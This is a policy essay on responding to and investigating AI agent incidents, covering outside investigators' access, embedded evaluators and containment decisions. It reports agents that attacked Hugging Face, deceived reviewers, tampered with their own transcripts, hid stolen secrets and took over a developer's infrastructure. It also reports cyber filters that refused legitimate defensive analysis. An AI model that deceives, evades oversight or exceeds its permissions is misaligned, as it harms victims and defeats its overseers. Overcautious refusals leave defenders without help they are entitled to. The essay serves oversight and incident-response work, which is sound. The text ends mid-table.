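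Freedom did not tell officials until 21 January that the tank had also contained a second product, called PPH. By then the water company had lifted the ban in every district based on tests for MCHM. Freedom's data sheet withheld the exact identity of PPH as proprietary, and the state had to order the company to reveal it. Laboratories then went back to test for PPH.

Federal health officials said their first review of the limited data on PPH raised no new health concerns, so the late disclosure may not have made anyone ill. The delay was still harmful because officials spent 12 days making decisions about drinking water with an incomplete list of what was in it, and they would have told 300,000 people to resume drinking it even if the second ingredient had been more poisonous.

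Trade secrecy explains only part of this. Freedom did not mention PPH for 12 days, and claimed trade secrecy only afterwards. Scientists also knew little about how toxic MCHM was, which no disclosure rule could have fixed.

The emergency rule would not have helped much either. It applies only when somebody asks, and a doctor who does not know about a second chemical cannot ask for its name. The rule is also meant for clinicians treating patients, so public health staff who want to assess a whole community's exposure have to use a separate route, which requires a written request and a confidentiality agreement in advance.

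### How far the rule carries over to AI

Elk River suggests two changes to the rule before anyone applies it to AI. The developer should disclose hazard information without waiting for a request, since a victim may not know whom to ask. Whoever runs the threatened service or protects the public should also have the right to immediate answers.

The harder problem is that some leaks do more than cost the company money. Knowing a chemical's name does not enable a nurse to poison anyone, and if she leaks it, a court can order somebody to repay the company's losses. But each person who learns an attack method for an AI system or the software around it can use it to do new damage, and no court can undo the disclosure. Disclosing first and signing a confidentiality agreement later therefore makes sense only for information that would do limited harm if it leaked.

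Much hazard information meets that test. The table shows how a developer and its responders could divide the rest.

| Information | Who gets it in an emergency | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Which model it is, what it has reached and how to stop it | Every affected organisation, at once, with any paperwork afterwards | The responder cannot act without it, and it helps an attacker little |
| How the agents are likely to behave | The same organisations, as a plain prediction | The training documents behind the prediction can wait for an agreement |
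| A flaw in the responder's own software | A person there whom the developer has rung back on a known number | Delay leaves the flaw open, but an impostor could use it elsewhere |
| Working attack code, or prompts that defeat safeguards | Named specialists who have to build or test the repair | An agreement cannot undo a leak |
| Instructions for a biological or chemical weapon | Vetted government experts only. Health officials get the likely effects and the protective steps. | Treating victims does not require the recipe |
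| Model weights | Nobody. The developer runs tests on the responder's behalf. | A thief could run the model without any safeguards |

The chemical rule also relies on the clinician being easy to identify, since a nurse has a licence and a patient. A caller who reports rogue agents inside a hospital's network may be a criminal looking for a way in. The agreed contact list solves most of this problem. If a victim isn't on the list, the developer can call back through the organisation's published switchboard, which takes a few minutes.

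For the first two rows of the table, the responder should decide whether there is an emergency, as the clinician does. A false alarm would do the developer little harm, and the developer can ask for a written explanation the next day. For attack code and anything below it, the developer or a government expert should also have to agree that there is an emergency. Some responders will then wait longer, and a developer could abuse its veto to hide an embarrassing flaw. To limit that, the developer should have to disclose the effect and the countermeasure immediately, even if it withholds the method.

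None of the three state laws on frontier models gives responders a right like the clinician's, but a developer can grant one by contract. Suppose Halden had done so before its valve accident. When the duty manager of a second utility asks how the agent got past its permissions, Halden's duty lead answers at once, "Through the maintenance account. Disable it and disconnect gateway F." Halden gives the sequence of commands only to the engineer who has to fix the vulnerability, after calling her back. The confidentiality agreement arrives the next morning.

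## Giving outside investigators access

Once the harm has stopped, oversight bodies want to know why it happened and whether the developer's explanation is right. Most of the evidence is inside the company, in its transcripts and in what its staff remember. Outside investigators need access to that evidence, and the developer usually decides how much they get.

### What each level of access can settle

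The table runs from the least access to the most. Its example questions concern Halden's fictional valve accident.

| Access | What it can settle | Question about the valve accident | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written answers | What the developer officially claims | Which version of H4 was running? | An outsider cannot tell whether the answer is true |
| Selected records | Whether a particular event took place | Did an agent open the valve? | The developer chooses the records |
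| Full records | How often something happened, and in what order | Had other agents tried the valve connection before? | There may be too much to read |
| Interviews | What staff knew, and why they acted as they did | Did anyone know that agents could get round the permission? | People forget, and some fear for their jobs |
| Running the model | Whether the behaviour recurs, and what triggers it | Does H4 do it again when a task stays blocked? | The model may behave differently in a test |
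| Inspecting internal systems | Whether the controls work and the records are complete | Would Halden's monitoring catch it next time? | It exposes the most secrets and takes the longest |

METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* is an example of the lower levels of access. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, drew partly on Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions, a draft of an internal review, and five passages missing from the public version of the company's risk report. Such material lets a reviewer judge whether a company's reasoning is coherent, but it's a poor way to check the facts behind that reasoning. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI went further and gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chain of thought.

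More access of one kind does not make up for a lack of another. For example, an investigator who has run a model for a month may still not know why an engineer dismissed an alert.

On 28 July 2026, METR published a proposal for investigating serious incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to be able to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour, see complete transcripts or test environments, and interview staff. Investigators would also search the training data to see how often the model had behaved similarly before. For a more thorough inquiry, they would remove parts of the training data and study the effect on the model's behaviour. METR expected all this to take weeks or months. The next day, it agreed to investigate the Hugging Face attack on much narrower terms.

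### METR and Redwood at OpenAI

OpenAI admitted Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000 by the team's estimate. The original plan allowed two days on site, but OpenAI invited the team back twice, for a total of six days.

OpenAI set the period under investigation, from 26 June to 13 July, and the two sides agreed on seven questions:

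- Which models took part, and did OpenAI use them only for tests?
- What instructions had the agents received?
- What did the agents do, and in what order?
- What was their reasoning, and how did it change?
- Did they try to conceal what they were doing?
- Did they work together, and how?
- Did the design of the test contribute to their behaviour?

OpenAI requested the last of the seven questions. Wijk and colleagues explain that everything outside those questions was out of scope, including the message boards that agents had used since May, the later takeover of parts of OpenAI's own infrastructure, and possible attacks on organisations other than Hugging Face. The team was not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, its handling of the incident or its planned repairs. It was also not to study how training had produced the behaviour, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other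 circumstances. The alert of 27 June fell within the period, but none of the questions covered the decision to let the test continue.

The investigators could study the transcripts only in OpenAI's offices. They could not search the company's systems themselves, but they could ask for more data. They also spoke with nine researchers in some depth. They could run GPT-5.6 Sol, which accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack, but not the research prototype behind the other 95%, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. The company said its own researchers could not use it either.

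Developers measure text in tokens, fragments that average about three-quarters of an English word, and limit how many a customer can process per minute. The team's limit and the amount of evidence both rose with each visit.

| | 29–31 July | 5–6 August | 15–16 August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcripts | About 80, later about 285 | About 285 | About 1,300 |
| Entries from the agents' message board | About 150,000, then all 1.2 million late on the last day | 1.2 million | 1.2 million |
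| Tokens per minute | 40 million | 180 million | 400 million |
| What the team could conclude | Nothing with confidence | Much about the agents' reasoning, but little about how well they coordinated | How the agents organised the attack |

The number of transcripts grew because the investigators could show that many were missing. OpenAI had chosen the 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in. The investigators took 100 random messages from the board, 15 of which concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and found transcripts from the agents that had written only three of those 15. OpenAI searched more closely and found six. When it repeated the check on a larger sample, it concluded that the 285 transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

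For the August visit, OpenAI used a simpler search that selected agents in contact with the main message board. The investigators repeated their check and traced 99 of 100 messages to agents in the new set. They estimate that the set contains a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board, because many transcripts are missing short stretches.

This check takes little effort and is worth copying. It needs two records of the same events, because someone who has only the transcripts cannot tell how many are missing. After the valve accident, an investigator could compare the commands in the utility's gateway log with the transcripts that Halden hands over.

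A second record also helps detect tampering. During the August work on the larger set, the team discovered that agents had altered parts of some transcripts. The changes it found were small and obvious, but it could not rule out subtler ones.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report except a general description of the inquiry's scope and terms. It commented on drafts four times, and the investigators changed some of the structure and tone in response. Their private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, and the investigators paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed details of how it had trained and used the research model. The investigators state that nothing OpenAI removed was important to their conclusions, except where they say otherwise.

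Because the team had access only on site, it could not look anything up when it continued writing between visits and after the last one. In one case, it added an account of an agent sacrificing its own task for the group, but could not check whether the agent had gone through with it. An agreement should let investigators return, or put questions to someone with access, until they publish.

### Reading 1,300 transcripts

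Many of the transcripts ran to several million tokens. If we assume an average of 5 million, the whole set came to 6.5 billion tokens, or almost 5 billion words. At 250 words a minute, one person would need 250 hours to read a transcript of average length. Three people reading ten hours a day could not have finished one in their six days on site.

The table compares them with AI models working at the limits OpenAI set. The team searched the full set for 12 kinds of behaviour, such as deceiving people or evading security checks, so the table also gives the time for 12 readings.

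| Reader | One reading of all 1,300 | Twelve readings |
|---|---|---|
| Three people, ten hours a day | About 30 years | About 356 years |
| AI at 40 million tokens a minute | 2 hours 43 minutes | 32 hours 30 minutes |
| AI at 180 million tokens a minute | 36 minutes | 7 hours 13 minutes |
| AI at 400 million tokens a minute | 16 minutes | 3 hours 15 minutes |

At the original limit, the 12 searches would have taken most of a two-day visit, before anyone followed up on the results. The real times were probably longer, because AI analysts reread passages and a badly worded search has to run again.

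The investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol for their analysis, but its cyber safeguards at first interfered with the work, much as commercial models had refused to help Hugging Face in July. OpenAI then provided the model without those filters, which the team calls crucial. Even complete records are of little use if the only available model refuses to analyze them. An access agreement should therefore name the analysis model, the filters to switch off, the token limit and who pays, and the parties should test the arrangement on old transcripts beforehand.

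The AI analysts read quickly but unreliably. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one transcript, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository and gave the change a harmless-sounding description. The analyst did not clearly flag the deception. The team had a second AI analyst review the case, and it suggested that the first might have made the behaviour sound too worrying.

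The AI analysts produced well over a thousand pages, far more than three people could check. They also ran on one of the two models that had carried out the attack. The investigators noticed no deliberate lies from them but were not confident that they would have detected any. Even so, the team thinks a similar investigation would have been impossible in the time available without AI.

A model from another developer could check the first model's work, although OpenAI would be unlikely to want its transcripts on a competitor's servers. An open-weight model running on machines in OpenAI's own offices would avoid that problem. The investigators could also set aside some hours to read random passages themselves, since a summary doesn't show what its author missed.

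### Who controlled the inquiry

The main criticism is that OpenAI set the terms of the inquiry. The Indian Express quotes Buck Shlegeris, Redwood Research's chief executive, as saying the inquiry covered only a small part of the events, and arguably not the most important one. He thinks the agents' takeover of OpenAI's infrastructure reveals more about how serious the incident was and whether the company is fixing the problem. His criticism carries some weight because Redwood's chief scientist was one of the three investigators.

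Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI employee now at the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, rejects trade secrecy as an excuse for keeping investigators out. She points out that outsiders get access to nuclear and aircraft systems, whose makers also have intellectual property to protect.

In a footnote, the investigators reply that METR's work depends on good relations with developers, and that they knew a harsh inquiry might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after the next serious incident. They say this influenced some of their decisions about drafting and redactions, but they stand by their conclusions. OpenAI says the collaboration sets an important precedent and that it will use what it learned to support future investigations better.

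The reply is realistic. METR could not compel OpenAI to give it access, and OpenAI provided more time and data than it had promised, even after the team had shown that OpenAI's first selection was incomplete. But an investigator who hopes to be invited back has a reason to soften criticism, and readers can't tell which sentences that affected. It helps that the report lists what was out of scope and identifies where redactions mattered. Any voluntary inquiry can do the same with little effort, though these disclosures leave the out-of-scope questions unanswered.

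### Embedded evaluators since September

An embedded evaluator works inside the company for weeks or months instead of arriving after an accident. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model shortly before its release could not have caught the July incident, which arose much earlier in development. The research prototype supports this argument because OpenAI never meant to release it.

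On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to admit such evaluators, and Sam Altman of OpenAI said his company would do the same. The companies have kept these promises to different degrees.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access". Under the terms reported in Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or company practices, but it can require narrow redactions. METR may question these redactions in public as long as it does not reveal the withheld information. By contrast, evaluators on Anthropic's lowest tier of access need the company's approval to publish.

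OpenAI named four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe two of the agreements. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* summarises all four.

| Evaluator | Task | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people assess risks with about the same access as Anthropic's own risk teams | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture |
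| SecureBio at Anthropic | Reviews the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in a risk report | Needs approval to publish |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people spend four months checking whether models secretly work against their developer | OpenAI chooses the staff they can interview |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Spends six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour | Sees only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved |
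| METR at OpenAI | Looks for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) | Narrower than METR's own proposal of October |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Studies the inner workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme but argues that it falls short of Altman's pledge. He thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work. Mother Jones (2026), in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all*, objects that OpenAI gave each assessor different terms and kept the final say over much of what they may examine.

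The limits on talking to staff matter most for investigating incidents. If an employee who is not on the approved list approaches Apollo's team, the team has to bring in OpenAI before any substantive conversation. The team can publish what staff tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or the team establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, adds that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

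These rules would have been a serious obstacle in July, when the warning signs were spread across several teams. An assessor who could speak only to approved researchers might never have met the person who answered the 27 June alert.

Staff also have to feel safe talking to outside investigators. While OpenAI was still finalising the contracts, it dismissed three employees for what it called breaches of its rules on sensitive information, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. Two of them believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, but OpenAI disputes this. Even if OpenAI is right, its remaining staff may now hesitate to speak to an assessor.

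Anthropic's arrangements have weaknesses too. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays one of its evaluators, the consultancy Accenture, and already runs a joint business group with it. In an open letter, evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, the security specialist Jacob Krell doubts that METR's team of six can audit a leading AI company, and expects them to spend most of their time just keeping up with its documents.

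A delay before publication is easier to defend. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the principles OpenAI proposed in September include time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This is sensible for a flaw that an attacker could use, provided the agreement sets a final date.

### Investigators the developer does not choose

Embedded evaluators and invited investigators share a weakness, because the developer picks them and can stop inviting them. Several other arrangements avoid this.

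| Arrangement | Who picks the investigators | Can the developer refuse? | When they start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invited inquiry | The developer | Yes | After an incident (in July, nine days after OpenAI found the link) |
| Embedded evaluator | The developer | Yes | Before any incident |
| Resident inspector | A regulator | No | Before any incident |
| EU evaluation | The European Commission | Only at the risk of a fine | When documents are not enough, or to investigate a systemic risk |
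| Ortega's proposed right to evidence | A government agency | No | After an incident |
| Accident board | The board | No | Within hours of an accident |

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations resident inspectors, who are government employees, in offices at the power plants they supervise. Its rules have long required operators to give them the same immediate access as regular employees, and have barred plant staff from announcing an inspector's arrival. Apollo's agreement does nearly the opposite, since the company hears about an unplanned conversation before it properly begins.

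A resident inspector at an AI developer could have asked about the message board in May or June. But plants change slowly enough for inspectors to learn them over years, while a developer may replace its models several times during one inspector's posting. Governments would also have to recruit people the developers want to hire.

### Powers to demand evidence

The European Commission has the broadest existing powers. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, it can demand documents and information from the developer of a general-purpose model. If these are not enough to determine whether the developer is complying, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can request access to the model through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. A developer that refuses, or gives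 misleading information, risks a fine.

This access covers written answers, records and running the model. Neither article mentions searching a developer's offices or interviewing its staff. The powers also may not extend to an internal prototype like the one in July.

In the United States, state attorneys general can issue subpoenas, as Alabama's did after the July attack. A subpoena can force a company to hand over documents it would not volunteer. It also brings in the company's lawyers, and an engineer who expects to appear in a lawsuit is unlikely to speculate freely about what went wrong.

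Ortega's proposal, which includes the 24-hour notice, would give a government agency a legal right to gather evidence after an incident, so investigators would not have to worry about future invitations. If Congress extended the regime to internal systems, an agency could ask about an incident like the takeover of OpenAI's infrastructure whether or not the developer wanted it to.

Legal powers to obtain records do not reduce the time needed to read them. An agency that received 1,300 transcripts without a suitable model to analyse them would face the same 30 years of reading, and a developer could comply with the law by sending everything. A statute should therefore either require developers to provide working analysis tools with the records or fund the agency to run its own.

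### Accident boards

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates aviation accidents but neither regulates airlines nor prosecutes them. It can enter the site, examine records and issue subpoenas. Manufacturers and airlines take part because the board needs their engineers, but they may not send lawyers or insurers as their representatives. The board alone writes the analysis and determines the probable cause. Federal law keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages, which gives companies less reason to dispute the wording. The board can only recommend changes, so another body has to order them.

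On 5 January 2024, a panel blew out of a Boeing 737 in flight over Oregon. Two months later, Jennifer Homendy, the chair of the National Transportation Safety Board, told a Senate committee that Boeing had still not supplied the names of the 25 people on the crew responsible for doors. Boeing handed them over that day. The company could not find any record of who had opened and closed the panel at the factory, and its security cameras had recorded over the footage. In June, a Boeing executive gave reporters information about the investigation that the board had not released, and the board cut off Boeing's access to its investigative material.

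That sanction shows a different relationship from the one at OpenAI, where the company decided what the investigators could see and publish. The missing records show that even a board with subpoena powers depends on what a company has kept. AI developers have an advantage here if nobody deletes the logs and the agents cannot access them, because their systems can log every action automatically.

An AI accident board would need technical staff, secure premises and a rule about which incidents it must investigate. Aviation investigators know what a normal flight looks like because there have been millions of them, but the July team had no comparable baseline for a thousand agents working together, and a new board would not have one either.

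Until a government sets up such a board, customers can write some of its features into their contracts. The utilities that use Fieldwork could require Halden to admit an investigator of their choice after any injury, let that person interview staff without a manager present, and redact material only for stated reasons. Halden keeps its transcripts for 90 days, so the contract should also bar Halden from deleting them as soon as anyone reports an accident.

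## How responders act before they understand the system

The outside investigators needed six days in OpenAI's offices to work out how the July agents had organised themselves. Hugging Face had to stop the same agents without seeing any transcripts or knowing whose agents they were. It succeeded because the most useful early steps, such as cutting connections and replacing passwords, work against almost any intruder.

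### What Hugging Face did without knowing the attacker

The agents broke in on Saturday 11 July 2026. Several of Hugging Face's security tools raised alerts that weekend, but noze, an IT firm, reports that Hugging Face's systems did not connect the alerts or give them enough priority. Most of what the agents tried failed, which made the successful steps harder to spot. Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* quotes Hugging Face as saying it had to piece together thousands of faint signals from several systems while the agents kept trying new routes. Hugging Face eventually recognised the break-in with the help of an AI model that sorts its alerts. Its staff cut the agents' network access on Monday, and the last recorded action came at 14:14 UTC.

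When Hugging Face published its first notice on Thursday, it had taken most of the steps in the table but still could not answer the questions beside them.

| What it did not know | What it did anyway | What the answer would have added |
|---|---|---|
| Who was behind the attack | Shut the attacker out, rebuilt the affected machines and told the police | Someone to phone who could stop the agents at their source |
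| Which model the attacker used | Closed both routes that it had found into its systems | How inventive the next attempt might be |
| What the attacker wanted | Replaced the affected credentials and began replacing others as a precaution | Which datasets to check first |
| Whether customers' data was affected | Advised all users to replace their access tokens | Which customers to warn directly |

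Hugging Face also mistakenly assumed that people had started the attack. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Fortune that the company had probably caught it before "the initiating humans were put in the loop". The remark appeared in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) on 20 July, a day before OpenAI explained that nobody had ordered the attack. The mistake did little harm because none of the steps in the table depended on it. It could have done more if Hugging Face had left a connection open to watch for the human operator, as security teams sometimes do.

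Hugging Face did not need a theory to report to law enforcement either. It had no suspect to name, but a dated report lets the police compare one victim's evidence with another's. The July agents had also entered accounts on four other services, whose owners might have filed their own reports.

### The models that refused to help

Hugging Face had to analyze more than 17,000 logged events to find out what the agents had taken. It used AI for this and says the work took hours instead of days. It first tried commercial models, but the analysis required submitting many real attack commands, and the providers' filters blocked them.

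In June, the US government used export controls to halt distribution of Fable, one of the two Anthropic models that later refused Hugging Face's requests, after reports that someone had bypassed its cyber safeguards. Anthropic re-released it on 30 June with stricter filters. The Stack, a technology news site, quotes Anthropic as admitting at the time that it had deliberately set the filters to block some requests it knew were probably harmless. Two weeks later, Hugging Face's requests looked harmful. An investigator may submit exactly the same commands as an attacker, so a filter that checks only the text cannot tell them apart.

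Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from China's Z.ai that it ran on its own machines, to help decode what the agents had hidden. According to noze, a simple search of the logs had found only a quarter of the secrets that Hugging Face found after working out the agents' encoding. If it had replaced only the credentials visible in the logs, most of the stolen ones would still have worked. Responders who don't yet have a full analysis should therefore replace every credential that an affected machine could read.

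The refusals quickly became a political issue. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, said that the filters had "impaired defensive security". Delangue told Fortune that defenders need the same abilities as attackers, and that open models are the fastest way to supply them. His company, Hugging Face, makes its money from open models, so he has an interest in that view. In its own notice, Hugging Face wrote more cautiously that the episode is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

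SANS Internet Storm Center advises security teams to test their AI tools on real malicious material before they need them, and to keep a model that runs locally as an alternative. Hugging Face had the staff and hardware to set one up during an attack. A water utility probably doesn't, but it could require its security firm by contract to have a local model ready.

### What trusted access would have changed

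OpenAI addresses the problem by checking who is asking. It started a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026, five months before the attack. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* reports that individuals verify their identity, companies apply on behalf of their teams, and both can reach higher tiers by proving more about their work. One of the models on offer, GPT-5.4-Cyber, refuses less security work than the standard version and can examine a suspicious program without its source code, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*.

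OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to the programme after the attack. CyberScoop reports that this gives Hugging Face more advanced models for finding flaws in its own systems. If the two companies had arranged this in the spring, Hugging Face could have tried another model when Anthropic's refused. It might have started the analysis sooner, though a model may refuse some requests even from vetted users.

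The attack would probably have lasted just as long. The log ends when Hugging Face shut the agents out, so reading the whole log faster could have sped up the clean-up but not the containment. Access to a model also would not have revealed whose agents they were. Hugging Face would have uploaded its stolen passwords to the company whose agents had stolen them, without either side knowing.

Joining also takes some legal work. The programme's contract terms require customers to cover OpenAI's costs if a third party makes a claim over use of the access that breaks the rules, and they remove the usual limits on the customer's liability. Government bodies that cannot legally accept this are exempt, and there are separate terms for government access. A hospital's lawyers should read those clauses well before an attack. They could also ask for permission to upload live attack material, a promise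 that doing so won't suspend the account, and the phone number of someone on OpenAI's security team.

### The rule for an unidentified chemical

When nobody has identified a hazard yet, fire crews follow a routine from the *Emergency Response Guidebook*, which the transport authorities of the United States, Canada and Mexico publish together. The current edition, from 2024, covers the first phase of an accident, before specialists arrive.

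Crews approach from upwind and uphill, without rushing in. They keep people out of the area before trying to identify the substance, using warning placards, shipping papers and anyone at the scene who knows the load. They then assess what is at risk, call for help and decide what to do.

If responders can't identify the cargo, they use Guide 111. It sets a starting distance of at least 100 metres in every direction, or 800 metres if a tank is on fire. Once they have a name, they switch to the guide for that substance, which may call for a longer or shorter distance. The guidebook also warns against assuming that a gas is harmless because it has no smell.

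Crews identify a material before they act on it because their usual tools can make things worse. Water puts out most fires, but some metals react violently with it. Crews can keep people 100 metres away without knowing any chemistry, but using water is risky until they know what is burning. US rules help them find out quickly by requiring most shipping papers for dangerous goods to carry an emergency phone number. Whoever answers must know the material or be able to immediately reach someone who does.

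The routine needs some changes for an AI system. Distance offers little protection on a network, so responders have to isolate the system by cutting every route it could use, and they may miss one. Unlike a chemical, an AI system can also look for a way around its containment, as the July agents did, so a quiet hour after disconnection is weak evidence that the danger has passed.

### Steps that are safe in ignorance

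Before anyone understands the system, a step is fairly safe if the responder can undo it and it limits the harm whichever explanation turns out to be right. Other steps depend on facts that only the developer is likely to have.

| Step | Before the developer answers? | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnect an affected machine from the network | Yes, if people can keep the service going | Leave it switched on, because its memory may hold evidence |
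| Copy logs to storage that the machine cannot reach | Yes | An agent may already have altered some of them |
| Cancel old credentials and issue new ones | Yes, after disconnecting | An agent still on the machine could read the new ones |
| Stop the automatic processing of incoming files | Yes | Work will pile up |
| Cut a model on the responder's own machines off from its developer | Ask first, unless harm is spreading | The developer may use the same connection to stop it |
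| Send the agent new instructions | Ask first | Nobody outside knows how it will react |
| Restore a system from a backup | Ask first | The backup may contain files that the agent left |
| Reconnect | Ask first | Other agents may still be running elsewhere |

The order of the first few rows matters. If the utility's staff issue new passwords while the machine is still connected, an agent can collect those too.

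A rule that responders ask the developer before acting should have a time limit, because the developer may not answer. In July, Hugging Face had nobody to ask. Its staff restored service by rebuilding the affected machines instead of trusting what was on them. Rebuilding is slower than restoring the previous day's backup, but it works without the developer's advice.

### Driverless cars at fires and in a blackout

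Police and fire crews already deal with AI systems they cannot question. In January 2023 a driverless car run by Cruise approached the hoses at a fire in San Francisco. Firefighters trying to keep it off the hoses succeeded only when they smashed its front window, the city's transport officials told the state regulator. At another fire in the city a few weeks later, a police officer shouted at a Waymo car to stay where it was and put a flare in front of it. The local news site Mission Local published the body-camera footage.

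California already required companies to give emergency services a plan for such encounters, but firefighters had no time to consult one during a fire. They acted on the risk that the car might burst a hose, and left the reasons for its behavior for later. Neither improvisation was certain to work, but both were sensible because losing a window or a flare matters much less than losing the water supply.

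Responders have an easier time when they can talk to the company. In June 2024 an officer in Phoenix stopped a Waymo car that had been driving on the wrong side of the road. The car pulled into a car park and lowered its window, and the officer spoke through it to a Waymo employee.

That arrangement works for one car at a time. In December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and the traffic lights went dark. The AI Incident Database's *Emergency responders* summarises reports that Waymo's cars sent so many requests for remote confirmation that the delays made the traffic jams worse. City officials ordered the whole fleet off the road. Waymo later paused its service and announced changes to its software and emergency procedures.

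The officials could give that order without knowing why the cars were stopping. A mistaken order would also have done relatively little harm, because most passengers had another way home. Other responders should expect the developer's phone line to fail in the same way. If Fieldwork malfunctions everywhere at once, Halden's duty lead can't talk to 11 duty managers at the same time.

The same database lists a Zoox car that reportedly drove into a fire scene hidden by smoke. Zoox then issued a recall to improve how its cars detect heavy smoke. Tape that would stop a human driver may not stop a car whose sensors don't register it. Crews who are unsure what a machine can detect should block its path with something solid.

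### When isolating pays

Suppose the duty manager at one of the utilities sees a pump timetable change at midday, which her Fieldwork sheet lists as a warning sign. Disconnecting the gateway would cost 1 unit, mostly for staff to do the agents' work by hand. Waiting would cost 10 units if an agent is spreading harm, and nothing if the change is harmless.

If she puts the chance of spreading harm at *p*, waiting has an expected loss of 10 × *p*. Isolating has a loss of 1 either way, so it has the lower expected loss whenever *p* is above 10%.

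| Chance that harm is spreading | Expected cost of waiting | Cost of isolating | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5 | 1 | Wait |
| 10% | 1 | 1 | No difference |
| 30% | 3 | 1 | Isolate |
| 50% | 5 | 1 | Isolate |

A responder can be right to disconnect the system even when she is fairly sure that nothing is wrong. If she thinks there is a 30% chance of a problem, she expects a false alarm 70% of the time.

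One fact from Halden can reverse her decision. If the duty lead says, "One of our engineers made that change, and here is the entry in the log," the chance may fall from 30% to 2%. The expected loss from waiting is then 0.2, so she should leave the gateway connected. If she had started at 5% and the duty lead said, "Two other utilities saw the same thing an hour ago," the chance might rise to 50%, and she should disconnect at once.

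Other facts affect whether isolation will work, which the calculations so far have taken for granted. If it works with probability *q*, it prevents an expected loss of 10 × *p* × *q*, which must exceed 1 for isolation to be worthwhile. Suppose *p* is 50%, and Halden reveals that the agents can also get in through a maintenance account. Disconnecting the gateway alone might then have a 10% chance of stopping them. That would prevent an expected 0.5 units of harm, less than the 1 unit lost by disconnecting it, so it isn't worth doing on its own. If she also disables the account, and that raises the chance to 90%, the two steps together prevent 4.5 units. They are worth taking unless disabling the account causes a large loss itself.

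She also has to decide how long to wait for the call. This example assumes that harm builds up at 1 unit an hour for ten hours and that Halden will give a definite answer. If she waits *t* hours and isolates only if the answer is bad, the expected loss is *p* × (*t* + 1). That stays below 1 for waits shorter than two hours and 20 minutes when *p* is 30%, one hour when it is 50%, and 15 minutes when it is 80%.

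She may not have to choose. Nearly all the cost of disconnecting Fieldwork comes after three hours, when two of the utilities need a night operator. She can disconnect it immediately, phone Halden, and reconnect it before then if the answer is reassuring.

The figures are invented, and no duty manager will know *p* to the nearest 10%. But the break-even point is worth working out beforehand for each service, because it shows how little evidence responders need before taking a step that would do little harm if it proved unnecessary.

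### Matching containment to severity

The same reasoning is much harder to apply when the step is shutting down a power grid. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) proposes a framework for the most serious cases, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is "extremely costly" or impossible. Its response plans cover the "extremely costly" cases. For the impossible ones, it argues for investing beforehand in measures such as manual power plant shutdown controls that no software can bypass.

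He separates hostile failures, which he calls adversarial, from accidental ones. In a hostile failure, an AI system deliberately works against human control. In an accidental one, people lose control because many systems interact too fast for anyone to intervene, or because society depends on AI too heavily to switch it off.

How a measure starts and ends depends on whether responders face an accident or a hostile system. For accidents, Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers, which trip automatically and are easy to reset, like the trading halts that stock exchanges impose when prices plunge. For hostile systems, he recommends escalating in steps. Officials authorise each step, with more senior officials authorising harsher ones, and keep it in place until they have verified that the threat is gone.

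He then grades the measures in three classes.

| Class | Hostile system | Accidental failure |
|---|---|---|
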